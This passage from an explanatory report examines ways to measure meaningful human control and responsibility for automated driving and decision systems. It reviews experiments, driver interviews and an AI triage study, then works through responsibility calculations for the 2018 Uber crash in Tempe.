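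Half of the students had a difficult version of the task, with a sensitivity of 1, and the other half had an easier one, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 87 per cent correctly. They did 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were mainly for practice. They gained a point for each correct answer, and lost one point for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

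In the second experiment, 30 students did the difficult version with two accurate systems. One was set to the same priorities as the students. The other was set so cautiously that it flagged almost every defective item and 65 per cent of the intact ones.

| Task | System | Calculated | Observed | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Difficult | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
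| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Difficult (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Difficult (second experiment) | Accurate, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculated and observed averages rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but the calculated figures range from 12 to 87 per cent and the observed ones only from 43 to 85 per cent. The model's error was largest when students with a difficult task had an accurate system with the same priorities, and the same happened in the second experiment. These students overestimated themselves and trusted the system too little. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the red and green squares, so their larger causal share made their work worse.

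Some of the observed responsibility scores are hard to interpret because a person and a system can reach the same answer independently. From the published accuracy figures, we can calculate that a student with the easier task who made the best use of the rectangles and completely ignored the accurate system would have had a responsibility score of only about 78 per cent. The observed 60 per cent is therefore about 18 points below the score for ignoring the system.

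Felt responsibility also followed observed responsibility closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between the six averages. But it was measured with questions about reliance, such as whether the student had used the system's indications to choose an action, rather than whether the student would feel guilty about a mistake. The answers depended most on how good the students thought the system was, rather than on how much they had actually contributed.

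Most of the participants were engineering undergraduates at one university, and they found out after every trial whether they had been right. Drivers rarely get such clear feedback. The experiments support using the model to predict how people will share a simple, repeated task with an automated adviser, but they are weak evidence about someone who supervises a car for an hour and then has two seconds to react.

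### An average does not grade one crash

Suppose the operator who departs from the advice 10 per cent of the time has a crash. She may have followed wrong advice to continue, or ignored correct advice to brake. Her score is 0.47 either way, because it describes her behaviour over many cases, not what she did in this one.

The 0.47 is an average, and no single case has that value. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. The operator's choice therefore carries about 0.15 bits beyond the advice itself when she follows the advice, which happens 90% of the time, and about 3.3 bits when she departs from it. The weighted average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, is about 0.47. The 3.3 bits cannot be read as her share in a single departure, because they are more than three times the total uncertainty of 1 bit.

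Chockler and Halpern's method can distinguish a crash in which the operator followed the system's wrong advice from one in which she ignored its correct advice. In the first, her decision and the advice both score 1, provided she would also have followed correct advice. In the second, her decision scores 1 and the advice scores 0. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their measure is not meant for finding fault after the event, and leave that for future work.

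Averages also weight cases by how common they are, regardless of how much harm is at stake. An operator who corrects a car's automation once in a thousand cases scores about 0.01, even if that one correction saves someone's life. A regulator who relied on the score might conclude that the operator is unnecessary.

The model also assumes that the behavior of the operator and the automation doesn't change over time. Drivers get tired and learn, and manufacturers update software, so an average from last year may not apply today. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly to see whether it stabilizes. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the model on a simple system and presents the analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

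*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) looks at people and vehicles moving around each other, and bases causal responsibility on how far one party reduces the actions feasible for another. If a cyclist can safely swerve, brake or keep going, and a car then pulls up so close that she can only brake, the car has removed two of her three options. An assessor could make this comparison for a single moment, without knowing how often the driver follows the automation's advice, and even if nobody gets hurt. But a simple count treats all options as equally valuable, and the cyclist may care much more about losing her only way to avoid a pothole than about losing two ways to go faster.

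## Testing what the operator can do and feels

In Chockler and Halpern's calculation, a driver who gets a warning one second before a crash scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the assessor thinks she could have braked in time. Because the formula cannot answer that question, the assessor needs evidence about what drivers in her position can do. The assessor could observe such drivers in a test, ask them to rate their own control, or interview them at length, but these methods often give different results.

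### Whether there was time to act

A driver who takes over from the automation has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. An assessor can compare the time the driver needs for all this with the time available. For example, if a level 3 car prompts the driver to take over 8 seconds before it reaches roadworks, a driver who needs 12 seconds cannot act in time, however willing she is.

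Takeover times vary greatly between people, as the range of 2 to 26 seconds cited by Calvert and colleagues suggests, so a typical time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need. Suppose half of a test group takes over within 5 seconds and 90 per cent within 12. An 8-second warning would give a typical driver 3 seconds to spare, but between 10 and 50 per cent of drivers would not have enough time.

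A driver may respond quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel after 2 seconds and swerving into the next lane. Researchers therefore also measure how hard drivers steer and the *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed.

In a *silent failure*, the automation makes a mistake without warning, so the driver has to notice it herself. A test in which the car always signals the driver to take over leaves out noticing the mistake, the most important step at level 2.

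Whether a driver notices a problem depends on her *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley, an engineer who wrote the best-known definition of the term, divides it into perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. To test it, an assessor can pause a simulator without notice, blank the screen, and ask the driver where the other vehicles are and what they are about to do. The driver might know that a motorcycle is ahead but not that her car is drifting towards it. However, pausing interrupts the task the assessor wants to study, and is impossible on a real road.

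### Watching for a long time

People are bad at watching for rare events. Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. The driver of a level 2 car has to stay similarly vigilant for the whole trip.

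*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites research on drivers who had used reliable level 2 automation for a long time. Many had begun to look around as passengers do, and some had fallen asleep. The underlying problem is that operators who rarely have to intervene lose practice and come to depend on the machine, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

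Suppose a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that needs correcting once every 1,000 kilometres. She practises correcting it about 15 times a year. If the manufacturer makes the car ten times as reliable, she will practise only once or twice a year, and she may be less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

Testing how operators respond to rare failures takes many hours. A driver who faces a failure every two minutes in a simulator will be much more alert than one who has driven for an hour without any problems. But if each session lasts an hour and contains only one failure, the assessor needs 100 hours of driving to observe 100 responses.

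### Skills, rules and knowledge

Daniel Heikoop and colleagues at Delft looked at which abilities drivers need at each SAE level, using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's 1983 distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as staying in a lane, is so well practised that it needs little thought. Rule-based behaviour means applying a learned rule in a familiar situation, as when drivers give way at a roundabout. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

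According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, Heikoop's team used this framework to count the tasks that drivers need to perform at each level, including new ones that the automation introduces. They found a critical gap between what cars demand and what drivers can supply, especially around level 3, where the driver must take over in an emergency. An invented takeover illustrates the difficulty:

| Kind of behaviour | What the driver must do | What makes it hard |
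|---|---|---|
| Skill | Steer and brake smoothly | She has not touched the controls for an hour |
| Rule | Recognise the signal and switch off the automation | Her driving lessons did not cover it |
| Knowledge | Work out why the car needs help | She was not watching and has only seconds |

A count of tasks does not include how long each one lasts. "Watch the road" is one task whether the trip takes ten minutes or five hours, so a smaller gap at level 2 would not mean that supervising a level 2 car is easy. The framework also describes drivers in general, so an assessor who wants to know about a particular driver still has to test her.

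The 11 Dutch driving examiners in Heikoop's focus group thought monitoring should not be a key part of driving. They believed it would require extensive training and personal traits that not everyone has. They also worried about *automation surprise*, in which a system does something its operator does not expect. They wanted driver assistance to be intuitive, easy and fun. Some preferred drivers to learn from experience, but this leaves it unclear who is responsible for the car while its driver is still inexperienced.

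Santoni de Sio and colleagues are more hopeful and conclude that people should seriously try to train drivers to interact with automated cars. A focus group cannot settle this disagreement, but researchers could test it better by training half of a group of drivers to monitor and comparing how many silent failures each half catches after an hour on the road.

The Delft team planned a large simulator study of how personality affects takeovers, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic they instead ran two small studies, each with one of the researchers as the only participant. They found that a measure of heart-rate variation was useful for detecting changes in workload during a takeover, and that lane keeping improved with practice over 81 attempts. One participant is enough to check that a measure works, but not to learn how drivers differ. The improvement with practice suggests that a single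 attempt is a poor measure of what someone can learn to do.

A driver may also fail a test because of the car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* warns organisations that license drivers and remote operators that tests using a badly designed system will measure how well people cope with bad automation instead of how competent they are.

### The feeling of being in control

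An operator who can act may still feel that the machine is doing everything. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the *sense of agency*. Tiebosch's master's thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), distinguishes explicit measures of it, usually questionnaires, from implicit measures, which use perceptual effects that people do not consciously report.

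A well-known implicit measure is *intentional binding*, in which people perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it was. Suppose an operator presses a button and a tone sounds 250 milliseconds later. She estimates the gap at 200 milliseconds on average. When a machine moves her finger onto the button, she estimates it at 240. The 40-millisecond difference is the sign of her sense of agency.

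With this measure, the operator cannot easily adjust her answer to seem more responsible. But it requires a distinct action and a distinct effect, so it suits a button that approves a manoeuvre better than continuous steering. The cause of the shortening is also unclear. One possibility is that acting takes mental effort, which changes how people perceive time.

In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues asked people to supervise a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation. As the automation did more, participants reported less control and the shortening of the perceived time between action and effect became weaker, so the explicit and implicit measures agreed. In other experiments, automation increased the sense of agency. In 2015, Wen Wen and colleagues asked people to steer a dot to a target by pressing keys. Participants felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken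 key presses, even though they had less direct influence on the dot.

Tiebosch argues that such results support the tracking condition. He also cites experiments in which a system went against people's immediate intentions without reducing their sense of agency, because it served their broader aims. These findings fit the idea that a system can be under someone's control when it follows their more distant reasons.

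But the evidence covers only what people feel, and an operator could feel the same way about a machine that happens to do what she wants without tracking her reasons. Wen's participants felt more in control partly because the computer hid the effects of their errors. An assessor who treated that feeling as proof of control would give high grades to operators who did not know how much help they were getting.

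The feeling still matters in practice because people who feel they did not cause an action are less likely to accept moral responsibility for its results. A low sense of agency may also make drivers less engaged, so an assessor could treat a low rating as a reason to check whether the driver would intervene when necessary.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines ratings, behaviour and open-ended questions in one experiment. In a driving simulator, 24 people with an average age of 29 wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a two-lane rural road, using a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour, and they had no pedals. They had to steer into the opposite lane to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

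After one trial without automation, each person did four trials with each of two kinds of automated steering:

- In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel where the car wanted to go and correct it.
- In *traded control*, the automation let go when the driver turned the wheel with more than a small amount of force. It began to take over again after the driver's force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

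In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him, and gave no warning. The researchers had told participants that the automation might make mistakes and that they would have to intervene. After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties of meaningful human control, and the other two were about safety and trust.

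The researchers made eight predictions about how shared control would differ from traded control:

| Behaviour | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | As predicted |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | As predicted |
| Smallest time to collision | Longer | As predicted |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | As predicted |
| Conflict between driver and automation | Lower | No clear difference |
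| Steering reversals | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's movement | Lower | No clear difference |
| Distance from the automation's planned path | Greater | No clear difference |

The largest differences were in takeovers and reaction time, both about 1.3 standard deviations. However, the researchers measured both differently in the two modes. With shared control, they counted a takeover each time the driver began to push against the automation. With traded control, they counted one each time the driver's force made the automation stop steering, which could not happen again until the automation had resumed steering. This could produce fewer takeovers with traded control even if drivers behaved the same way. Time to collision does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that shared control helped, although the difference was smaller and statistically weaker.

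The researchers predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, for example that drivers who reacted sooner would feel more in control, but only one held. When driver and automation pushed against each other more, participants gave lower ratings for how well the car understood their intentions (slope −0.34).

With 15 tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 54 per cent if the tests are independent and no real links exist. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0033. The link between conflict and feeling understood has a p-value of 0.001, so it remains significant after this correction.

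The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance and did not adapt to the driver, so it did not understand anyone. Participants' ratings reflected how well that path and the steering forces happened to suit them. A manufacturer could therefore raise the rating by adjusting the steering forces, without making the car any more responsive to the driver's reasons.

Participants who reacted more slowly felt more in control (slope 0.24), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The p-value of 0.014 would not pass the stricter test, so this may be a chance result.

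If the link between feeling in control and reacting slowly is real, complacency could explain it, since people who feel in control may pay less attention. The researchers doubt this because shared control had both higher control ratings and faster reactions. But their statistical model accounts for the mode, so the slope reflects differences between trials within the same mode. Shared control could make drivers faster and more confident overall even if the most confident drivers in each mode were the slowest. A stronger reason for doubt is that participants gave their ratings after the trial, so we do not know how confident they were before the car went wrong.

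The researchers also suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may make drivers feel that they are doing more. If so, people who used more force should also have felt more in control, but the two were almost unrelated. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the greatest force in a trial could have come at a moment other than the correction.

Participants rated their responsibility as high in both modes. They had been told to intervene, and seem to have accepted that duty whether or not the system made it easy to fulfil. Their written answers varied more. One participant felt less responsible when the shared steering seemed to force them into a manoeuvre, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do.

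Each trial lasted less than two minutes, every automated trial contained a failure, and participants soon had reason to expect one, so the experiment does not show how well drivers can supervise a car for hours. Most participants were students or researchers, and many had little experience of automated cars. The experimenters regard the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

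### Control over an automated triage assistant

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested a different division of control into three parts:

- *Subjective control* is how much control people feel they have.
- *Normative control* is their ability to make the team of human and machine follow rules set by an outside authority.
- *Moral control* is their ability to make the team act on their own moral values.

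Twenty-one people without medical training played the role of a hospital doctor in a pandemic in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19. They had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. There were only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Each participant first worked alone and then with three versions of an AI assistant in random order. One version gave information and advice, another shared the patients with the participant, and the third made all the decisions after receiving instructions.

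Participants did not report feeling significantly more or less control with any version, and their satisfaction with the decisions afterwards did not clearly differ. The paper's abstract says that people "were able to exercise more control" with the first two versions, but the ratings of control do not support this. When the assistant decided alone, participants found the task less believable and felt less moral pressure.

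To measure normative control, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience which decisions fitted the ethical guidelines. Overall, 54 per cent did. Participants did best when they shared the patients with the assistant, second best when it advised them, and worst when they worked alone, though not significantly worse than when the assistant decided everything.

Participants scored lowest when they worked alone, which is odd for a measure of control, because they had the most control when nobody else made any decisions. Following guidelines requires skill as well as control, and the assistant may have supplied some of the skill. Practice may also have raised the later scores, since everyone worked alone first. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure of control and acknowledge that a team may follow the guidelines by coincidence.

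Some violations may have been deliberate. Participants seem to have realised that if they gave intensive care to everyone who qualified, no beds would be left for sicker patients who arrived later. The nurse judged each patient separately without knowing how many beds were free, so a decision to save a bed could count as a mistake.

To measure moral control, Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed. They then scored how well the decisions matched these values, from −1 to 1. The average score was close to zero in every condition, and they conclude that their way of finding out people's values was unsuitable. Simple questions may not have made participants think deeply enough.

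The measure may also be misleading when patients differ in how ill they are. The third version of the assistant made every decision using a formula that included the participant's own values, yet its average score was −0.14. In that formula, being seriously ill instead of mildly ill added two points, while a social characteristic such as marriage could add only a fifth of a point. Suppose a participant wants to give priority to married people, and the assistant sends home a married woman with mild symptoms. Under the measure, this would count as violating the participant's values, although the participant might well agree that she does not need a bed. To fix this, the assessor would have to compare patients who are equally ill, since better questions about values would not solve the problem.

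### What Tesla drivers reported

Laboratory participants know someone is testing them and rarely have time to get bored. Suryana and colleagues instead analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove Teslas in everyday life. The drivers used Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving, called FSD Beta, which could also make turns and drive on city streets. Both systems required constant supervision. Tesla warned FSD Beta users that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

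To assess tracing, the researchers took four requirements from Tesla's instructions. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car, and remain responsible for it. The table gives the number of drivers who mentioned each theme. Some drivers mentioned several.

| Requirement | Theme | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Keeps both hands on it | 39 |
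| | Keeps one hand on it | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Alertness | Watches the surroundings | 17 |
| | Discusses attention on motorways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Readiness to act | Discusses control of the steering wheel | 19 |
| | Discusses control of the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
| Responsibility | Accepts control and responsibility | 19 |

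Only 19 drivers clearly accepted responsibility, but the other 80 did not necessarily reject it, because many may not have mentioned it. Drivers generally knew the rules but differed in how closely they followed them. One rested his hands under the wheel on motorways and moved it slightly when the car prompted him. Another no longer paid full attention on familiar roads.

Many drivers were more prepared to intervene with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. One described being "hyper aware" with FSD Beta, while another said he let his guard down with Autopilot because he trusted it more. Drivers were therefore more alert with the system they thought less reliable. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, but it does not justify making cars less reliable, because more alert drivers might still have more crashes if the car makes more mistakes.

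The researchers count keeping hands on the wheel and staying alert as knowledge, although the interview questions were about what drivers usually did. A driver who keeps one hand on the wheel may know that the rule requires two. An assessor who used these answers to score understanding in the evaluation cascade could mistake disobedience for ignorance and recommend unnecessary training.

The interviews show how drivers explain their behaviour, but not how common that behaviour is. The researchers recruited people mostly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. Drivers may also have been reluctant to admit to breaking the rules, which makes the accounts of those who did admit it more credible.

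Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues had earlier used the same interviews to study tracking in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They looked for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and staying in a lane, and noted whether the car had done what the driver wanted. All 37 mentions of feeling unsafe concerned behaviour that went against the driver's reasons, but so did 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe.

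One driver said he felt very safe because he kept his foot near the accelerator and could override the car if it braked suddenly. An assessor who treated this feeling as evidence of tracking would wrongly attribute to the car a feeling that came from his own precautions.

The 2025 analysis examined four safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and found no driver who felt positive about a feature that had failed to work as Tesla intended. The two analyses reached different results from the same interviews because they looked for different words and compared the car's behaviour with different expectations. For example, a car can brake as its maker intended but in a way its driver dislikes.

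Even researchers who use the same definitions may classify answers differently. In the simulator study, two people coded participants' written answers for 57 factors that might affect their sense of control. They initially agreed on only 38 and resolved the rest through discussion. An assessor who uses interviews should therefore report how well the coders agreed before discussion.

### When the measures disagree

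Suppose a driver rates her control at 9 out of 10, but in the simulator she needs 9 seconds to take over and the car gives her 6. Her behaviour is better evidence of whether she can act in time, and it suggests that she cannot. Given her rating, she probably does not know this, which makes the problem worse because she has no reason to watch the road more carefully or ask for training. Averaging the two results and calling her control moderate would be misleading.

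Another driver might rate his control at only 3 but avoid the motorcyclist easily in every trial. He can act, so the assessor should ask why he feels he can't. In the simulator study, some participants felt they were losing control when the steering wheel pushed against them. If he has the same complaint, the designers could reduce the force without changing anything about the driver.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of whether someone understands their duty. One Tesla driver said he kept his hands on the wheel mostly to avoid penalties from the car. A camera would record the same behaviour in a driver who felt responsible, so the assessor has to ask the driver. But if a driver says he is always alert and the camera shows him looking at his phone, the footage is better evidence of what he did. His answer may still show that he knows what the rule requires.

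Before deciding that a driver is mistaken, the assessor should check that the measures cover the same period. In the simulator study, a rating covered a whole trial, while the reaction time came from a few seconds of it. A driver could have felt in control for most of the trip but not when the car steered towards the motorcyclist. Asking for ratings during the task would interrupt it. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest recreating the situation afterwards, asking the person to make the decision again, and interviewing them as they decide.

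Test results and interview answers may also describe different conditions. If a driver reacts within 3 seconds in a short simulator test but says in an interview that she stops paying attention on familiar motorways, both may be true. The assessor should then treat 3 seconds as her best reaction time, and test her again after an hour of uneventful driving before relying on it.

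## Grading one crash from start to finish

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a good case for using the measures together because the car recorded both what its software did and where its operator was looking. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automation. The car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

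The facts below come mainly from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report on the crash. The board investigates crashes to prevent others and does not assign blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg.

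| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately moving along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
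| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the operator; plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

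Uber had also limited the car's braking in three ways:

- In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car gave her no alert when it began.
- The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, although the car could reach about 9. It braked that hard only if this would prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.
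- Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off whenever Uber's automation was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

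The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

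In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two employees in each test car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with an operator inside.

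### Who was involved, and why the car did not brake

An assessor's list would include the operator, Uber's developers, Uber's managers, Volvo (which had made it possible for Uber to turn off Volvo's safety systems) and the Arizona officials who allowed the tests. It could also include the city of Tempe, which had built a brick path across the median that looked like a place to walk, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Listing the developers and managers separately keeps the assessor from assuming that each group knew what the other did.

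Herzberg belongs in the causal calculation because the crash depended on her decision to cross. But she neither designed nor used the car, so the tracing condition does not apply to her.

The behaviour to explain is that the car did not brake for her.

| Reason | Whose reason | When it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a television show | Operator | Within the previous hour |
| Avoid violent braking for false alarms | Developers | While designing the software |
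| Run more test cars | Managers | About five months earlier |
| Make testing easy (presumably) | Arizona officials | By August 2015 |
| Take care not to hit pedestrians | Lawmakers and the public | Long before |

The operator's reason is the nearest in time. But if closeness means how directly a reason acts on the car, the developers' reason is nearer, because it stopped the software from braking during the final seconds, while the operator's reason only kept her from intervening. The assessor therefore has to choose what closeness means before using the proximity scale to determine which reason was closer to the crash.

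The car did track some of these reasons. It would have responded immediately if the operator had braked, and it followed exactly the developers' wish to avoid false alarms. It failed to track the most distant reason in the table. Uber's later changes support this. The developers revised the software to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and in Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The original software could therefore have responded to this reason if the developers had built it in.

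### Scoring understanding and duty

The scores below run from 0 to 5 and are only an illustration, because neither the NTSB nor the Delft researchers scored anyone involved in this crash.

| Aspect | Agent | Score | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Automation | 5 | It steered and set the speed until 0.02 seconds before impact |
| | Operator | 0 | She was not steering or braking as the car approached |
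| | Developers | 0 | They could not steer or brake from outside the car |
| | Managers | 0 | They could not steer or brake from outside the car |
| Involvement | Operator | 2 | She was in the driver's seat but often looked away |
| | Developers | 4 | They decided when the car would brake |
| | Managers | 4 | They decided how many operators to use and how often to check them |
| Understanding and use | Operator | 3 | She had three weeks' training and had completed the route 73 times, but relied on the car too much |
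| | Developers | 4 | They knew the braking limits but made too little allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks |
| | Managers | 2 | They underestimated how easily operators stop paying attention |
| Duty | Operator | 4 | Her training covered the phone ban and her duty to watch the road |
| | Developers | 2 | They left emergencies to the operator without alerting her in time |
| | Managers | 1 | They had no safety plan and made few checks |

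The scores for the developers' and managers' duty are the least certain, because what people understood was inferred from what they did. A manager who neglected the duty may still have understood it.

The best scores on the four aspects are 5, 4, 4 and 4, so the cascade gives a final score of 4 out of 5. This is surprisingly high for a crash in which neither the car nor anyone at Uber did anything in time. It combines the developers' understanding with the operator's sense of duty. Under the compromise rule, which takes each person's lowest score on involvement, understanding and duty, the operator and the developers each get 2 and the managers get 1, so the final score is 2. Adding the Arizona officials would probably not change either result, because they reviewed nothing and would score low on every aspect.

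Changing one disputed score can halve or double a final grade. A stricter rater could reasonably lower the operator's score for duty from 4 to 2, because Uber covered the phone ban in training but did not ask operators to sign it or give them a separate copy. The cascade's final score would then fall from 4 to 2, while the compromise would stay at 2. If a more generous rater instead raised the developers' score for duty from 2 to 4, the cascade would stay at 4 and the compromise would rise from 2 to 4.

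### Degrees of responsibility

For the causal calculation, assume that any one of these changes would have prevented the collision, even if nothing else had changed:

- The operator watched the road.
- The developers left Volvo's automatic braking on.
- The managers kept a second employee in the car.
- Herzberg did not cross there.

No other change is necessary in any of these cases, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the operator, the developers, the managers and Herzberg the same score of 1.

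The evidence for these assumptions varies. The NTSB checked the sight lines and lighting and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations, so if all 20 variations are equally likely, the developers' average score for turning the braking off is at least 0.85. The score would be higher for Herzberg's death than for the collision, because the car hit her at under 16 kilometres per hour in the other three simulations, and people usually survive that. The assumption about a second employee is the weakest, because that person used to sit in the passenger seat noting events on a laptop and might also have been looking down.

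The one-second delay in braking gets a lower score, 1/2, because the developers would have had to raise the braking limits as well as remove the delay. By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding the collision already required harder braking than Uber allowed. Even both changes might not have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it needed about 21 metres to stop at full braking, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly.

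A different assumption about the operator also changes the result. The board noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. An assessor might therefore decide that she could not realistically have watched the road throughout unless Uber had also monitored her attention. She then scores 1/2, because one other thing, Uber's monitoring, would have had to change. The managers still score 1 if an alarm that sounded whenever she looked away would have been enough to make her watch.

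However, that assumption is more plausible for an operator whose mind wanders than for one who watches a television show. On her first loop of the route that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The board called this deliberate, but also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

### What each of them could have known

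The degree of blame averages responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible, or should have. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the car away from a crosswalk. The operator knew that the automation was still under development, and her training had covered such pedestrians. Say she should have thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the automation would fail to handle this one. If she was looking away, her braking would have prevented the crash whenever the automation failed, so her degree of blame is 0.5.

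The developers knew more about the software's limits, so say they should have put the chance of failure at 80 per cent. But they did not know whether the operator would be looking at the road. Managers could have learned from the videos how often she looked away. If they had found the 34 per cent recorded on the night of the crash, the company's degree of blame for not providing another safeguard would be

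0.8 × 0.34 = 0.27

This calculation pools what the developers and managers could have known, which is reasonable only because they worked for the same company and could have asked each other. The probabilities of 50 and 80 per cent are invented.

The company also ran a whole fleet. By the time of the crash, its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Over ten such crossings, if each had the same risk and they were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be

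1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

If another safeguard would have prevented every collision, the company's degree of blame for at least one collision is also 0.96. An operator who expected to meet only one of these pedestrians would still have a degree of blame of 0.5. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place".

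### Why the information-based measure does not apply

A single crash with a known outcome has no uncertainty, so Douer and Meyer's ratio of remaining to total uncertainty would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

An assessor could instead use the 19 minutes of automated driving before the crash. The operator intervened only once in that time, 0.18 seconds after the alert sounded. The alert therefore predicted her only intervention very well, so her share would be close to 0. She had already looked up and could hardly have reacted to the alert so quickly, but the measure does not distinguish a response from a coincidence. A share near 0 would also be consistent with her small influence on the trip, but it would not show that her failure to brake made little difference.

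### Why the operator and the company change places

| Measure | Operator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in time | Nearer | Further |
| Closeness by direct effect on the car | Further | Nearer (developers) |
| Lowest score on involvement, understanding and duty | 2 | 2 (developers), 1 (managers) |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, if she could not stay alert without monitoring | 1/2 | 1 |
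| Degree of blame, one crossing | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Degree of blame, ten crossings for the company and one for the operator | 0.5 | 0.96 |

The operator gets the higher degree of blame for a single crossing because she knew she was looking away, while the company could hope she was watching. Over many crossings, the company gets the higher degree because a small risk on each trip adds up to a large one across the fleet. The company also scores higher on responsibility if the assessor treats her inattention as something it had to prevent.

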